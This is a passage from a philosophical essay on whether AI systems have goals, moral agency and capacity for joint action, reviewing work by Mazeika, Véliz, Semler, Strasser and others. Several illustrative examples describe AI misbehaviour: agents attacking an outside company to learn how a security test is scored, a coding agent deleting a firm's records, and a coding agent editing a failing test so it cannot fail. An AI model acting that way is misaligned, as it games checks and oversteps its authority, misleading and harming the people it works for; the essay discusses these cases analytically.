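In the block and maze experiments, people gave the models their goals. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ask whether models also have preferences that nobody deliberately programmed. They test whether a single set of utilities, numbers representing how much a model favours each outcome, can account for its choices across many scenarios. Their statistical model allows for some inconsistency.

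*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>*y*</sub><sup>2</sup>))

Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variability σ, and Φ, the standard normal distribution, converts the difference into a probability. Suppose the square root in the formula is 1 for every pair. If a model chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time, each pair differs by about 1 in average utility. A and C must then differ by about 2, so the model should choose A over C about 98% of the time. If it does so only half the time, its choices don't fit the formula.

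Mazeika and colleagues conclude that more capable models form increasingly coherent values. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on their method, reports their main finding as a closer match between choices and fitted utilities in larger models.

However, a program that always picks the alphabetically first option would have perfectly coherent preferences by this test, although it wants nothing. A model's ranking would be better evidence of a preference if it also guided the model's decisions in other settings.

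*Alignment Revisited* (2025) investigates this using the distinction in economics between stated preferences, which are what someone says they prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices in concrete situations show. The two often differ in people as well. A man may say he values exercise but spend every evening on the sofa. A gap between what a language model outputs about its values and what it chooses therefore does not by itself show that it has no preferences.

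*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the size of the gap between models' stated and revealed preferences also depends on how researchers measure it. Earlier studies usually forced models to choose between two options. In the 2026 study, allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions about values removed weak preferences from the comparison, and the remaining stated preferences matched the models' forced choices in concrete scenarios much better. When neutral answers were allowed in the scenarios as well, many models consistently answered that it depended or that they had no preference. The rank correlation between stated and revealed preferences (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones) then fell to around zero or below.

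A neutral answer may be sensible in a difficult case, so this does not show that the models choose at random. But it does suggest that a forced choice can make a weak preference, or none, look like a firm one. Anyone attributing values to a model should therefore check that they persist when the form of the question changes.

### Means and ends

Strasser and Wilby argue that machines reason only about means. They distinguish instrumental rationality, which is finding suitable means to a fixed end, from reflective rationality, which is choosing, evaluating and reconsidering ends. A navigation system may find a better route than any driver could, but it never considers whether the journey is worth making. They quote Dennett's remark that Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, lacked "diverse and shifting and self-generated ends". They also cite the computer scientist Stuart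 Russell, who observed that a machine's objective comes from outside it, whether as a goal or a reward.

Strasser and Wilby deny that machines have reflective rationality because it would require artificial general intelligence, which they thought unlikely to arrive soon. This is a prediction about technology, so it gives no reason to think that a machine could never choose its own ends. Chai and Railton deny that an agent's goals must be set from outside. Animals and people modify their own goals, which helps them cope with changing circumstances.

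Facal reports that Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, speaking at the Montreal symposium, defined agency as requiring interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness, and held that AI agents have only the first two. Jeff Sebo replied that biology and society shape people from outside too.

The objection is partly about where a goal comes from and partly about what a system can do with it. Sebo's reply answers only the first part. An accountant may audit a firm's books only because her manager told her to, but she still audits them intentionally. Cossette-Lefebvre could respond that the accountant took the job for ends of her own, such as supporting her family, and could refuse if the manager asked her to hide a fraud. A machine would need something comparable to weigh against the goals people give it.

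Current models may have a limited version of this. Everitt and colleagues note that developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A coding agent that declines to write a virus seems to respond to something besides its current instructions. That tendency comes from its developers, much as the accountant's attachment to her children comes from evolution, so Sebo's reply applies here. Even so, balancing one trained tendency against another falls short of asking whether either is worth having.

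A machine's goals can also change without anyone choosing to change them. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents in a simulation had an overall goal but spent part of the time on an instrumental goal, one pursued as a means. The longer they spent on the instrumental goal, the further the goals they stated at the end departed from the original one. These stated goals generally matched their behaviour. When the agents had switched goals without additional pressure, those that drifted almost always stated a mixture of the original goal and the competing one. People can change in a similar way, as when someone saves for a house and becomes attached to saving. The experiment shows that an agent can drift away from an assigned goal, which is different from rejecting it for a reason.

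*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that ran without any task. Each model showed its own characteristic pattern of behaviour rather than exploring at random. The paper attributes these patterns mainly to training on human text, not to self-awareness. The models may therefore have tendencies that no user gave them, but a tendency is not necessarily a goal, just as someone may hum while washing up without trying to achieve anything by it.

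Disobedience would not be enough to show that AI systems choose their own ends either. Suppose that AI agents taking a security test attacked an outside company to find out how the test was scored. If they did this to score well, they would have adopted a harmful sub-goal, but they would not necessarily have chosen the goal it served.

### What would count against each position

A Davidsonian can accept high scores on all of these tests, because a heat-seeking missile would also score well on pursuing its target. Preferences that change with the form of a question give some reason to doubt that a model has a network of desires. Corrections that carried over to many new situations would weaken this doubt. They would not refute Davidson's theory that thought requires language, because only a creature that thinks without language could be a counterexample, and a language model is not one.

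Kantians can accept that models pursue assigned goals skilfully and that those goals sometimes drift. A model would provide evidence against their doubts about machine agency if it rejected an assigned principle for a reason and kept rejecting it however people worded the request. Researchers would also have to show that the model wasn't just repeating a refusal it had learned in training.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent must sustain itself. Maze and block tasks don't measure this, so they can't show that a language model meets their conditions for agency. Test results could, however, weaken their view where it is used to explain behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros cited models' failure to notice their own mistakes as a sign that the models have no norms of their own. If systems with nothing at stake became as good as animals at detecting and correcting failures, that would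 remove this evidence, but it wouldn't refute the definition of agency.

Test results threaten Searle's position even less, because he held that the right behaviour could occur without any understanding. Evidence against his position would have to concern the causes of intentionality, for example a finding that the brain produces it through a form of organisation that a computer program can share.

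The view that agency comes in degrees is compatible with almost any mixture of results, since a system may score high on one dimension and low on another. This is a weakness if no result could count against the view. One result that would count against it is that a model's goal-directedness on one task doesn't predict its goal-directedness on others, because there would then be no general property to score. Everitt and colleagues found consistent rankings across tasks, which is modest evidence of such a property, but all of their tasks involved blocks, and they say that a proper study would need hundreds of tasks in many domains. A sharp division would also become more plausible if planning, stable preferences and the ability to revise goals all appeared together in models above a certain size. Mazeika and colleagues report a gradual rise instead, but only in the coherence of preferences.

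On Dennett's view, the goals we attribute to a system have to keep predicting its behaviour when conditions change. The goal of reaching the marked square predicts about 97% of GPT-OSS-20B's moves in the maze with the useless key, and an attraction to keys accounts for most of the rest. If every new maze required another such addition, the description would soon be as long as a list of the moves, and there would be no reason to say the model had the goal.

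## Whether moral agency comes in degrees

People who agree that the coding agent acts could still disagree about whether it can do wrong. Himma writes that people and dogs both act, but that only people can deliberate about reasons. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that takes food from campers. The bear is conscious and has a purpose, but it doesn't deserve blame. A Davidsonian would deny that the bear acts at all, but the same distinction applies to people, since someone in a severe psychotic state may act on purpose without being able to tell right from wrong. Intentional action is therefore not enough for moral agency, although Strasser and Wilby found that some commentators infer moral agency from it.

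Himma reports general agreement that moral agency requires two capacities, choosing freely and knowing right from wrong. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does in his rage. Himma divides knowing right from wrong into several abilities. A moral agent has to understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally without good cause. It also has to notice which facts make a principle relevant, such as a loaded gun pointed at someone's head, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

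Children acquire the abilities needed for moral agency over many years, and adults differ in how well they use them. This gives some reason to expect moral agency to come in degrees, and several philosophers have proposed scales that include machines.

### Scales for moral machines

James Moor distinguished four types of ethical agent, and Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, describes his classification as a dominant one in writing about AI. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences. An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers had ethics in mind, such as a cash machine. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical problems and work out solutions for itself. A full ethical agent can do the same and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

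Moor's two lower types describe how a machine affects people and what its makers intended. A program that assigns nurses to night shifts has ethical consequences, and a considerate designer may have limited how many nights in a row anyone works, but the program need not make moral judgments. The dispute about machines is mainly about explicit ethical agents. Véliz holds that any explicit ethical agent must also be a full one.

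Misselhorn thinks that a machine could be an explicit moral agent without being a full one. Kant contrasted a person who acts out of duty with a merchant who treats customers fairly only because it is good for business. Misselhorn places explicit moral agents between the two, because they respond to the morally relevant features of a situation but have no will or inclinations that could conflict with duty. Her example is a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. She calls this functional moral agency and thinks it depends partly on human purposes and interpretations, so the chatbot would stop being a moral agent if everyone died while it kept running, whereas the last surviving person would still be one.

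Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen assess the moral agency of machines on two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to moral values. An aircraft's autopilot has considerable autonomy but little sensitivity to values. A program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas may have more sensitivity but less autonomy, because the doctors make the decision. As with agency profiles, it may be impossible to say which of the two ranks higher. Wallach and Allen also distinguish two levels of morality below full moral agency. A machine has operational morality if its designers settled the moral questions in advance, and functional morality if it can assess some of them itself.

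Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that Wallach and Allen want to build systems that behave like moral agents, and are less concerned with whether the systems really are moral agents. Their scale can therefore measure engineering progress without showing that a machine high on the scale has any of the moral agency that people have. Semler also describes a proposed continuum from human moral agents to speed bumps, which are not moral agents but have their makers' moral intentions built into them. She doubts that people and everyday artefacts belong on one scale, and cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's remark that climbing higher trees does not bring anyone closer to reaching the moon. Her objection leaves room for a scale on which machines do approach human moral agency, but anyone who proposes one has to explain what machines and people have in common.

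### Accountability without responsibility

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. According to the definitions Véliz quotes, an agent is morally accountable for the good or evil it is the source of, but morally responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. If the coding agent deletes a firm's customer records, it may be accountable for the loss even though it intended nothing.

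Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on what an observer can measure. For example, an action *a* might be acceptable only if *v*(*a*), the number of records it destroys without permission, is no more than a limit *t*.

The agent is good if *v*(*a*) ≤ *t* for every action *a*, and evil if *v*(*a*) > *t* for some action *a*

If *t* is 0, a coding agent that destroys one record in 10,000 jobs is evil, and so is one that destroys thousands every day. An engineer could tell the two apart by counting violations, but the definition doesn't allow for degrees. Floridi and Sanders say that organisations, software and animals, including dogs, can be moral agents, without saying that any of these has only a little moral agency.

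Véliz rejects the separation of accountability from responsibility. She thinks it makes no sense to identify someone as a moral agent if we cannot evaluate them as responsible for what they do. Floridi and Sanders think this confuses identifying an agent with evaluating it. The disagreement is partly verbal, because Véliz uses "accountable" for someone who must answer to others and may deserve blame, while Floridi and Sanders use it for the source of a good or evil result.

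But storms also cause harm, and nobody considers them evil. Floridi and Sanders can exclude a storm by saying that it does not change the rules by which it operates, but it is hard to see why a system's ability to change its rules should turn the harm it causes into a moral wrong. Their notion is more useful for finding out which part of a complicated system went wrong, so that engineers can correct it or switch it off. Calling the system accountable also leaves open what its makers owe. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* asks whether a system that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

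### Intentions, feelings and moral zombies

Other philosophers set a minimum for moral agency that they think machines cannot meet. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers lack the required mental states, especially intentions to act that arise from an agent's own freedom. She still considered computers morally relevant because their makers' purposes are built into them, and she treated them as components of human action. On this view, the deletion of the customer records is part of what the people who built and used the coding agent did. Johnson's argument depends on the case that machines lack intentions, so a philosopher who accepts Dennett's or Dung's account of goals has less reason to agree.

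Himma argues that both capacities for moral agency presuppose consciousness. He thinks it is irrational to praise or censure something that cannot feel pride or shame, however sophisticated its calculations. This is a good reason not to scold a computer, but a person who lost the ability to feel shame after a brain injury could still do wrong by cheating a friend. Himma could answer that she is still conscious in other ways, but he would then need to explain why that is enough, since his point about praise and censure depended on feelings like shame.

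Véliz offers a more detailed argument based on the zombie from philosophy of mind, an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that behaves exactly like the person but experiences nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep promises and apologise without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that it would not be a moral agent, because a moral agent has to respond to moral reasons. A reason is something that matters to the agent, and nothing can matter to a being that feels neither pleasure nor pain.

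Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has no idea what pain is like. Véliz does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour if she has felt other pains. But she thinks that rules cannot replace this understanding. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer, but a nurse is right to vaccinate a child even if the child cries. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the rule will still lack other exceptions it needs.

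Véliz also discusses software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by targeting people in poor areas who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. The software cannot wonder whether this is wrong or leave for a more ethical job. In 2021 Véliz added that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons; one can only reprogram it. This is less convincing for current language models, which may decline to write a misleading advertisement and often change their output when a user gives an argument. Véliz could reply that the argument is just another input to a system that does not care about the people it might mislead. Her case then depends entirely on the claim that only a being with feelings can care.

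Véliz also worries that if people blame algorithms, the companies that design and use them may escape blame and become more reckless. That is a serious danger, but it does not show that machines cannot be moral agents. A manager who orders an employee to deceive customers is fully to blame even though the employee is a moral agent too.

### Moral agency without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, retains four demanding conditions for moral agency but argues that a being could meet them without phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. She does require access consciousness, meaning that information must be available for reasoning and memory.

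| Condition | What it requires | Semler's reason for thinking it possible without feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | Beliefs, desires and intentions that cause behaviour in the right way | Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything |
| Moral concepts | Using concepts such as "wrong" accurately and flexibly | A blind person can have the concept of red |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | Noticing moral considerations, treating them as reasons and deciding differently if they change | People sometimes follow their reasoning without feeling the force of the reasons |
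| Moral understanding | Explaining why something is wrong and applying the explanation to similar cases | These are abilities to reason |

To illustrate the third condition, Semler imagines a man choosing between two routes home, the quicker of which would injure a bystander. The man might recognize that the danger to the bystander matters morally and still not count it against taking that route. A moral agent has to count it and be able to change course because of it. If the bystander stepped aside, the quicker route would become acceptable.

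Semler and Véliz disagree most clearly about pain. Semler grants that a being without feelings would not know what pain is like. But it could know that people in pain want it to stop, what causes pain and how pain affects their behavior. She thinks this is enough to work out one's obligations. People who have never been refugees can understand why a refugee's situation matters morally, and people who cannot imagine an octopus's suffering can understand why causing it is wrong.

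Véliz would say that all these people have felt some pain, which gives them a starting point. Semler replies that ordinary sadness does not by itself enable anyone to understand depression. This shows that some experience of suffering is not enough for understanding, but Véliz claims only that it is necessary. Semler acknowledges that her examples involve conscious people and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She concludes that her opponents must now explain what feeling contributes that knowledge cannot. Those who base responsibility on emotions such as resentment and guilt have an answer, and she does not expect to convince them.

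The zombie does not settle the dispute either. Semler imagines one that harms somebody, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation, and she sees no clear reason to deny that it is responsible. Véliz considers a similar zombie and concludes that it is not a moral agent. Each describes behaviour that fits her own theory. A better test would be to look for a moral judgment that a being without feelings could not make or explain, however much it knew about other people's feelings. Véliz's vaccination example is not such a judgment, because someone can understand from medical facts alone why a brief pain is worth causing.

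Even if Semler is right, present machines may not meet her conditions. In her thesis, she argues that existing AI systems lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only a minimal level of the required moral competence. Researchers could test part of this by asking the coding agent to delete a set of records, and varying whether the records are spare copies or the only medical histories of a clinic's patients. A system that responds to moral reasons should treat the two cases differently, however the request is worded. It should also distinguish moral rules from conventions, as a child does who knows that a teacher can permit pyjamas at school but cannot make it right to hit a classmate.

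Formosa and colleagues also leave open the possibility that future systems could have limited moral agency without being conscious. They think a moral patient must be conscious, so such a machine could wrong people although nobody could wrong it.

### Capacity, status and blame

Semler says that existing machines have minimal moral competence but are not moral agents. These claims are consistent because the capacities for moral agency can vary gradually, while the status of moral agent does not. Blame for a particular act can vary separately from both. If kidnappers force a man to steal a neighbour's dog, he keeps all his moral understanding and is still a moral agent, but he deserves much less blame than someone who steals the dog for money.

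Semler argues that an act can be wrong even when nobody is responsible for it. She distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose acts can be right or wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also deserve blame. On her account, an agent that can act intentionally and has moral concepts is a deontic moral agent. To be a responsible moral agent, it must also be responsive to moral reasons and have moral understanding. One of her examples is Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who has a severe cognitive impairment. He kills animals and finally a woman without meaning to, and has some idea that he has done wrong, but Semler does not hold him responsible.

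This is a more plausible form of accountability without responsibility than the one Floridi and Sanders propose. It excludes storms and patches of ice, because they have no moral concepts. It also explains why people say a child was wrong to punch a classmate even when the child is not there to learn from the criticism.

A gradualist might prefer to call the child a partly responsible agent. Semler accepts that responsibility comes in degrees, but she thinks an individual either is or is not open to moral evaluation, although there may be borderline cases. Moral agency would then be a range property, one that everyone above a minimum has equally. The following comparison applies her distinction, and its judgments about capacity and blame are illustrative.

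| Case | Moral capacities | Can the act be morally wrong? | Blame for the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites a visitor | Few or none | Probably not | None |
| Six-year-old punches a classmate | Partial | Yes | None or a little |
| Adult steals under threat | Full | Yes | Little or none |
| Adult steals for money | Full | Yes | Full |
| Coding agent deletes records | Minimal | No, if Semler is right about current AI | None |

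Moral agency could still come in degrees in the sense that more or fewer moral requirements can apply to an agent, even if each requirement either applies or does not. A six-year-old ought not to punch people, but she may be too young to have a duty to keep a friend's medical condition secret. More requirements apply to her as she grows up. A machine might similarly become subject to a few requirements before others, but it would have to understand those few. If it merely produced the required behaviour, it would not yet be subject to any.

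### Sharing responsibility with a machine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences. Technology complicates this by influencing what people decide and how. Strasser (2021) assumed that some machines can be social partners with minimal moral agency, and looked for ways to divide responsibility between people and machines when both influence the outcome.

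One set of criteria concerns each partner's abilities in the interaction. A partner has a larger share of the responsibility if it can choose from more actions, intervene more often, and better predict the other partner's behaviour and the consequences. The other set concerns social roles. Parents are responsible for their children, and teachers have duties towards their students, before any particular interaction begins.

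When an adult and a child bake a cake together, both sets of criteria usually give the adult the larger share. The adult knows that the oven is hot, can stop the child from touching it, and has a duty to look after the child. The criteria sometimes conflict, as when the child notices smoke before the adult does. Strasser thinks it reasonable to give the adult's role more weight in such cases.

A machine has less of what makes an adult a moral agent, but Strasser argues that its abilities may put it closer to the adult's position than to the child's. The machine can process more data in less time, and people often cannot predict what it will do. Under present social roles, people have all the responsibility because every machine counts as a tool. Strasser suggests that society may need to revise these roles. She imagines a driving lesson in which an assistance system replaces the instructor.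 A human instructor who failed to prevent a crash would have a large share of the responsibility. If the system has the same abilities, she thinks, that is a reason to treat it similarly.

However, the human instructor not only reacts quickly but also understands that a crash could kill someone, and she can brake for that reason. Responsibility depends partly on moral understanding, but when we compare adults with children, it is easy to credit practical skill alone because the two usually increase together. A child can sometimes be more skilled than an adult and still understand less. Suppose a fast ten-year-old pushes his brother into a pond before their elderly grandfather can reach them. The boy had more control than his grandfather, who may not be to blame at all. But the boy's speed does not make him as blameworthy as an adult who did the same thing.

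### When the machine acts too fast for its partner

Suppose an assistance system is steering a car through a town at 54 kilometres an hour while a driver supervises. A box falls from a lorry 18 metres ahead, so the car will reach it in 1.2 seconds. The system responds in a tenth of a second, swerves into a cycle lane and injures a cyclist. The driver would need about two seconds to notice the swerve and take the wheel.

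Strasser distinguishes systems by how much people can intervene. A person fully controls an in-the-loop system, but can only start an out-of-the-loop system. With an on-the-loop system, both the person and the machine can influence what happens, and she thinks only these interactions can be social interactions with shared responsibility. The car is officially on the loop, but the driver can do nothing during those 1.2 seconds. This is a problem for her argument, which treats the machine's speed as a reason to increase its share of responsibility. If the machine is too fast for the driver to contribute, then by her own classification there is no shared interaction at that moment.

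The steering system's speed gives it causal control, but that alone does not make it blameworthy. An airbag also reacts before anyone in the car can, and nobody blames it for breaking a passenger's wrist. A faster processor would make the steering system respond sooner, but would not by itself make an identical swerve more blameworthy.

Data might seem more relevant, because a driver who knew a cyclist was there is more to blame than one who didn't. To see what data contributes for a machine, suppose the system compares expected harms by multiplying the probability of each collision by a number for how bad it would be. It estimates a 30% chance of hitting the cyclist if it swerves and a 90% chance of hitting the box if it brakes in a straight line.

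Expected harm of swerving = 0.3 × 100 = 30

Expected harm of braking = 0.9 × 40 = 36

The system therefore swerves. If its makers had rated an injury to a cyclist at 150 instead of 100, the expected harm of swerving would have been 45, and the system would have braked. Better sensors could improve the probabilities, but they could not determine how much a cyclist's safety matters. If the makers chose the injury rating, they have a clear share of the responsibility. They had less direct control if the system learned the rating from examples, but the choice still can't be the system's fault unless the system can respond to the cyclist's safety as a moral reason. The argument about speed and data therefore depends on the conditions that Semler and Véliz dispute.

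The argument for giving the machine a share of the responsibility has another gap. The driver's inability to intervene reduces her blame, but it would have to increase someone else's only if the total amount of responsibility were fixed.

Driver's share + makers' share + machine's share = 1

Ordinary cases do not follow this rule. If a driver has an entirely unforeseeable heart attack, he may bear no blame without anyone else bearing more. If two people together push a stranger's car off a cliff, each may be fully to blame. Strasser herself doubts that responsibility can simply be divided like a pizza. A machine's share of responsibility must therefore come from something about the machine, not from a lack of human control.

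People may also be responsible for decisions they made before the emergency. The driver might have used the system on a road its makers said it was unsuitable for, or the makers might have known that supervisors could not react in time. Misselhorn makes a related point about an autonomous weapon proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, which would prompt its operator to accept responsibility by entering a name and duty number. Misselhorn replies that a person cannot stay alert for long periods and then intervene within seconds, and may have no information except what the system provides. Entering a name does not give the operator the control needed to be responsible.

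Robert Sparrow argued that nobody may be responsible if an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully in a way its makers did not intend, could not have foreseen and could not stop. He concluded that armies should not use these weapons. One could accept that conclusion without blaming the weapon, because having nobody to hold responsible can be a reason not to use a machine.

Strasser also recognises that blame usually has consequences, and that it is unclear how anyone could punish a machine that cannot suffer. She suggests liability insurance for artificial agents as a temporary solution. Insurance could compensate the cyclist without anyone deciding whether the car was at fault, just as a dog owner's policy can pay for a bite without making the dog a moral agent.

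## Whether machines can be social partners

Strasser's proposal for sharing responsibility assumes that a person and a machine can do something together, which philosophers call joint action. Butterfill (2016), in *Joint Action*, collects the standard examples, such as two people painting a house or lifting a heavy sofa. Psychologists who study toddlers add tidying up toys and pulling handles in sequence to make a puppet sing.

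Doing something together takes more than doing it side by side. Two strangers who leave the same train may walk to the exit at the same pace, each taking care not to bump into the other. Two friends may make the same movements, but they are walking together. When a programmer and a coding agent fix a bug, they may be like the two friends, or the programmer may be working alone with a complicated tool.

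### Bratman's conditions for acting together

Michael Bratman explains the difference between the friends and the strangers by what each person intends. Suppose Ana and Ben are painting a house. On a simplified version of his view, they share an intention to paint it if they meet five conditions.

1. Ana intends that they paint the house, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they paint it because of both intentions, and by following plans that mesh.
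3. Each believes that they will paint it if both keep their intentions, and that each intention depends on the other.
4. The two intentions really do depend on each other.
5. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Ana and Ben then paint the house together if their shared intention leads them to paint it while responding to each other. For example, one moves the ladder when the other needs it.

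Plans mesh if they can all be carried out together. If Ana plans to paint the whole house red and Ben plans to paint it blue, their plans do not mesh, although both intend to paint the house. Plans that differ can still mesh, for example if Ana cares only about the colour and Ben only about the price of the paint.

Truly collaborative action requires more than meshing plans, as Bratman recognised. Strasser and Wilby imagine two people making hollandaise sauce, one of whom helps only because a crazed chef is pointing a gun at him. The helper whisks at the right moments but does not intend that they make the sauce, so the action is not truly collaborative.

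Common knowledge is the most demanding condition. For Ana and Ben to have common knowledge that they both intend to paint the house, each must know it, each must know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

*K*<sub>A</sub>*p*, *K*<sub>B</sub>*p*, *K*<sub>A</sub>*K*<sub>B</sub>*p*, *K*<sub>B</sub>*K*<sub>A</sub>*p*, …

Nobody thinks through the whole series; Ana and Ben get the same result by looking at each other and agreeing to start. But they still need to understand what intentions are and work out what the other has in mind. Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs*, objects that standard accounts therefore demand too much. Children tidy up with their parents years before they can explain what anyone else believes. Bratman can answer that his conditions are enough for a shared intention, but that there may be other ways to have one. A toddler or a machine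 that fails his conditions may still act jointly.

The coding agent seems to meet some of the conditions. If the programmer mentions that other programs rely on a function's name, the agent plans its repair to keep that name. If she changes a file while it is working, it can reread the file and adjust. It can also output a correct account of what she wants and what she expects it to do. Whether this amounts to knowledge depends on whether the agent has beliefs.

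The agent has more trouble with the first condition. Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing artificial system can intend an end, as opposed to finding means to an end that someone else chose. The agent also seems to fail the fourth condition. If the programmer changed her mind about the repair but forgot to say so, a colleague who noticed her loss of interest would probably stop and ask. The agent would keep working until it finished or reached its limit, because its work depends on the instruction and not on whether she still wants the result. A developer could make it ask her every ten minutes, but this would help little unless the agent had an intention that could depend on hers.

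Other philosophers think that acting together requires more than ordinary individual intentions. Searle held that people who act together have intentions of the form "we intend", which cannot be built from separate intentions of the form "I intend". Margaret Gilbert holds that they are jointly committed, so no one may simply drop out. If two friends are on a walk and one turns down a side street without a word, the other has a right to complain. A programmer whose coding agent stops halfway through a task may be annoyed, but she would complain to the company that sells it. She also owes the agent no explanation if she closes it in the middle of a task.

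### Strasser's weaker conditions

Strasser, in *From tools to social agents*, argues that the participants in a joint action need not have the same abilities, or have them in the same way. An adult and a small child can lay a table together even though only the adult could meet Bratman's conditions. Strasser calls such cases asymmetric, and asks how little the weaker participant can contribute before the other is acting alone.

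Her answer has two parts, minimal agency and minimal coordination. Minimal agency requires less than Davidson's network of beliefs. Minimal coordination consists of anticipating what the partner will do, having a minimal sense of commitment, and sharing a model of the world or exchanging social information. In *A Minimal Architecture for Joint Action*, Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010) likewise look for the least an individual needs to act jointly, and they emphasise keeping track of actions, predicting them and simplifying coordination. For example, two people carrying a sofa make it easier to coordinate when one of them counts to three before lifting.

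Strasser's account of anticipation relies on Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind, which requires keeping track of what others have encountered but not of what they believe. The coding agent could show this ability when working with the programmer. Suppose she reads a file and the agent then renames a function in it. If the agent has kept track of what she has seen, it should expect her to look for the old name and should tell her about the change. It would not need to tell her if she had watched it rename the function. An experimenter could vary what she has seen and check whether the agent's messages change accordingly.

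The concept of a sense of commitment comes from the psychologists John Michael, Natalie Sebanz and Günther Knoblich. Someone who is fully committed to a partner expects the partner to do their share and feels motivated to do the rest. Michael and colleagues hold that either component can occur alone, and Strasser treats one of them as enough. She adds that only one participant has to have a sense of commitment, and in the most minimal case that is the human.

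This makes the condition very easy for a machine to meet, because it requires nothing of the machine. A sourdough starter would also meet it if its owner felt that he must not let it down. The starter fails Strasser's other conditions because it anticipates nothing, so only those conditions distinguish it from a partner.

Strasser thinks an artificial agent qualifies as a social partner if it uses social abilities to contribute to a two-way exchange of social information. A critic may object that she has picked out the part of social life that is easiest to reproduce in a computer. A robot might detect from a man's slow replies that he is sad and lower its voice. A friend who sees that he is sad also has some idea of what sadness is like, and the man can tell that his friend does. On this view, people share an intention only because they already experience one another as conscious, and no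 amount of data about the other person can replace that experience.

Another objection draws on Kant, who held that people should never treat one another merely as means. A programmer uses her colleague's skills, but she would wrong him if she completely ignored his own aims. It seems that nothing can be both a mere tool and a partner, so a partner must be something that people *can* treat as more than a means. If the coding agent has no good of its own, nobody can treat it that way, however kindly they speak to it.

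Strasser can accept that conscious partners share something that machines lack, because she does not claim that machines are full partners. The Kantian objection is harder to answer this way. A toddler may understand very little of what her father is doing, but she has interests in the full sense, whereas the coding agent may have none. Strasser's best reply is that some joint actions do not depend on anyone's interests. Getting a sofa up the stairs, for example, depends on the other end rising at the right moment. But a motorised hoist can also do that, so she has to argue that the hoist is not a partner because it cannot anticipate anyone. A critic will reply that this inability makes the hoist a worse tool rather than less of a partner.

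### Junior partners and the AI-stance

Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, suggest that some interactions with language models are neither tool use nor properly social, and call them quasi-social. In these interactions, the human uses social skills, such as taking turns and guessing what the other will say next. A child talking to a doll could use the same skills, so the machine must also have features that make social reactions to it more than a pretence or a metaphor. For example, a user who asks a language model what it meant by its last answer is reacting as she would to a person, and this makes sense because the model, unlike a doll, can produce a clarification that fits what came before.

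Strasser and Schwitzgebel consider whether future language models might be junior participants in joint actions. Strasser arranges the possibilities in a series from mere tool use, through social interaction with machines, animals and infants, to interaction between two adults. She prefers a series to a single new category between tools and partners, because a third category would create two new borders, and some cases would again fall between categories.

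The coding agent is a plausible junior partner, but in a different way from a child. A four-year-old who helps her mother bake knows less than her mother about both what they are making and how to make it. The agent may know far more than the programmer about how to fix the bug. It is junior only in that the programmer decides what needs fixing, why, and whether the result is good enough.

Strasser and Wilby's AI-stance is a way of dealing with such one-sided partners. They think Dennett's intentional stance attributes too much to a machine and his design stance too little. The design stance leaves out the rational pattern in what a system does within its domain. The intentional stance works for a person in nearly every part of life, but we learn nothing from it about an artificial system outside the domain it was designed for. Someone who takes the AI-stance treats the machine as fully rational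 about means and as having nothing to contribute about ends. Among people, the two kinds of expertise usually go together, so an experienced builder knows both how to put up a wall and whether the house needs one. Strasser and Wilby think a person may defer completely to a machine about means.

The stance applies to machines only while they take part in a social interaction with a human, and Strasser and Wilby leave open how to regard the same machines at other times. It would allow a programmer to treat the agent as a partner in the repair without treating it as a colleague whose career or opinions she should consider. Dennett set a higher standard for colleagues, writing that a system like Watson would become one if it could fully take part in giving and evaluating reasons.

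Deferring completely on the means is risky, however. Suppose the programmer tells the coding agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent edits the test so that it can no longer fail. This is an efficient means to the end she stated, but it is useless for the end she had in mind, a program that works. To predict what the agent will do, she has to know which end it is in effect pursuing, but taking the AI-stance means ignoring that question. She also has to check the means for side effects that matter to her for other reasons. The stance suits a navigation system, whose users care about little except the route, better than it suits an agent that could do a job in many ways.

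It also depends on the machine having a definite domain. Strasser and Wilby wrote mainly about systems built for particular purposes. A language model can discuss bugs, recipes and grief within the same hour, and it is hard to say where its domain ends.

### Simulation, sociomorphing and working animals

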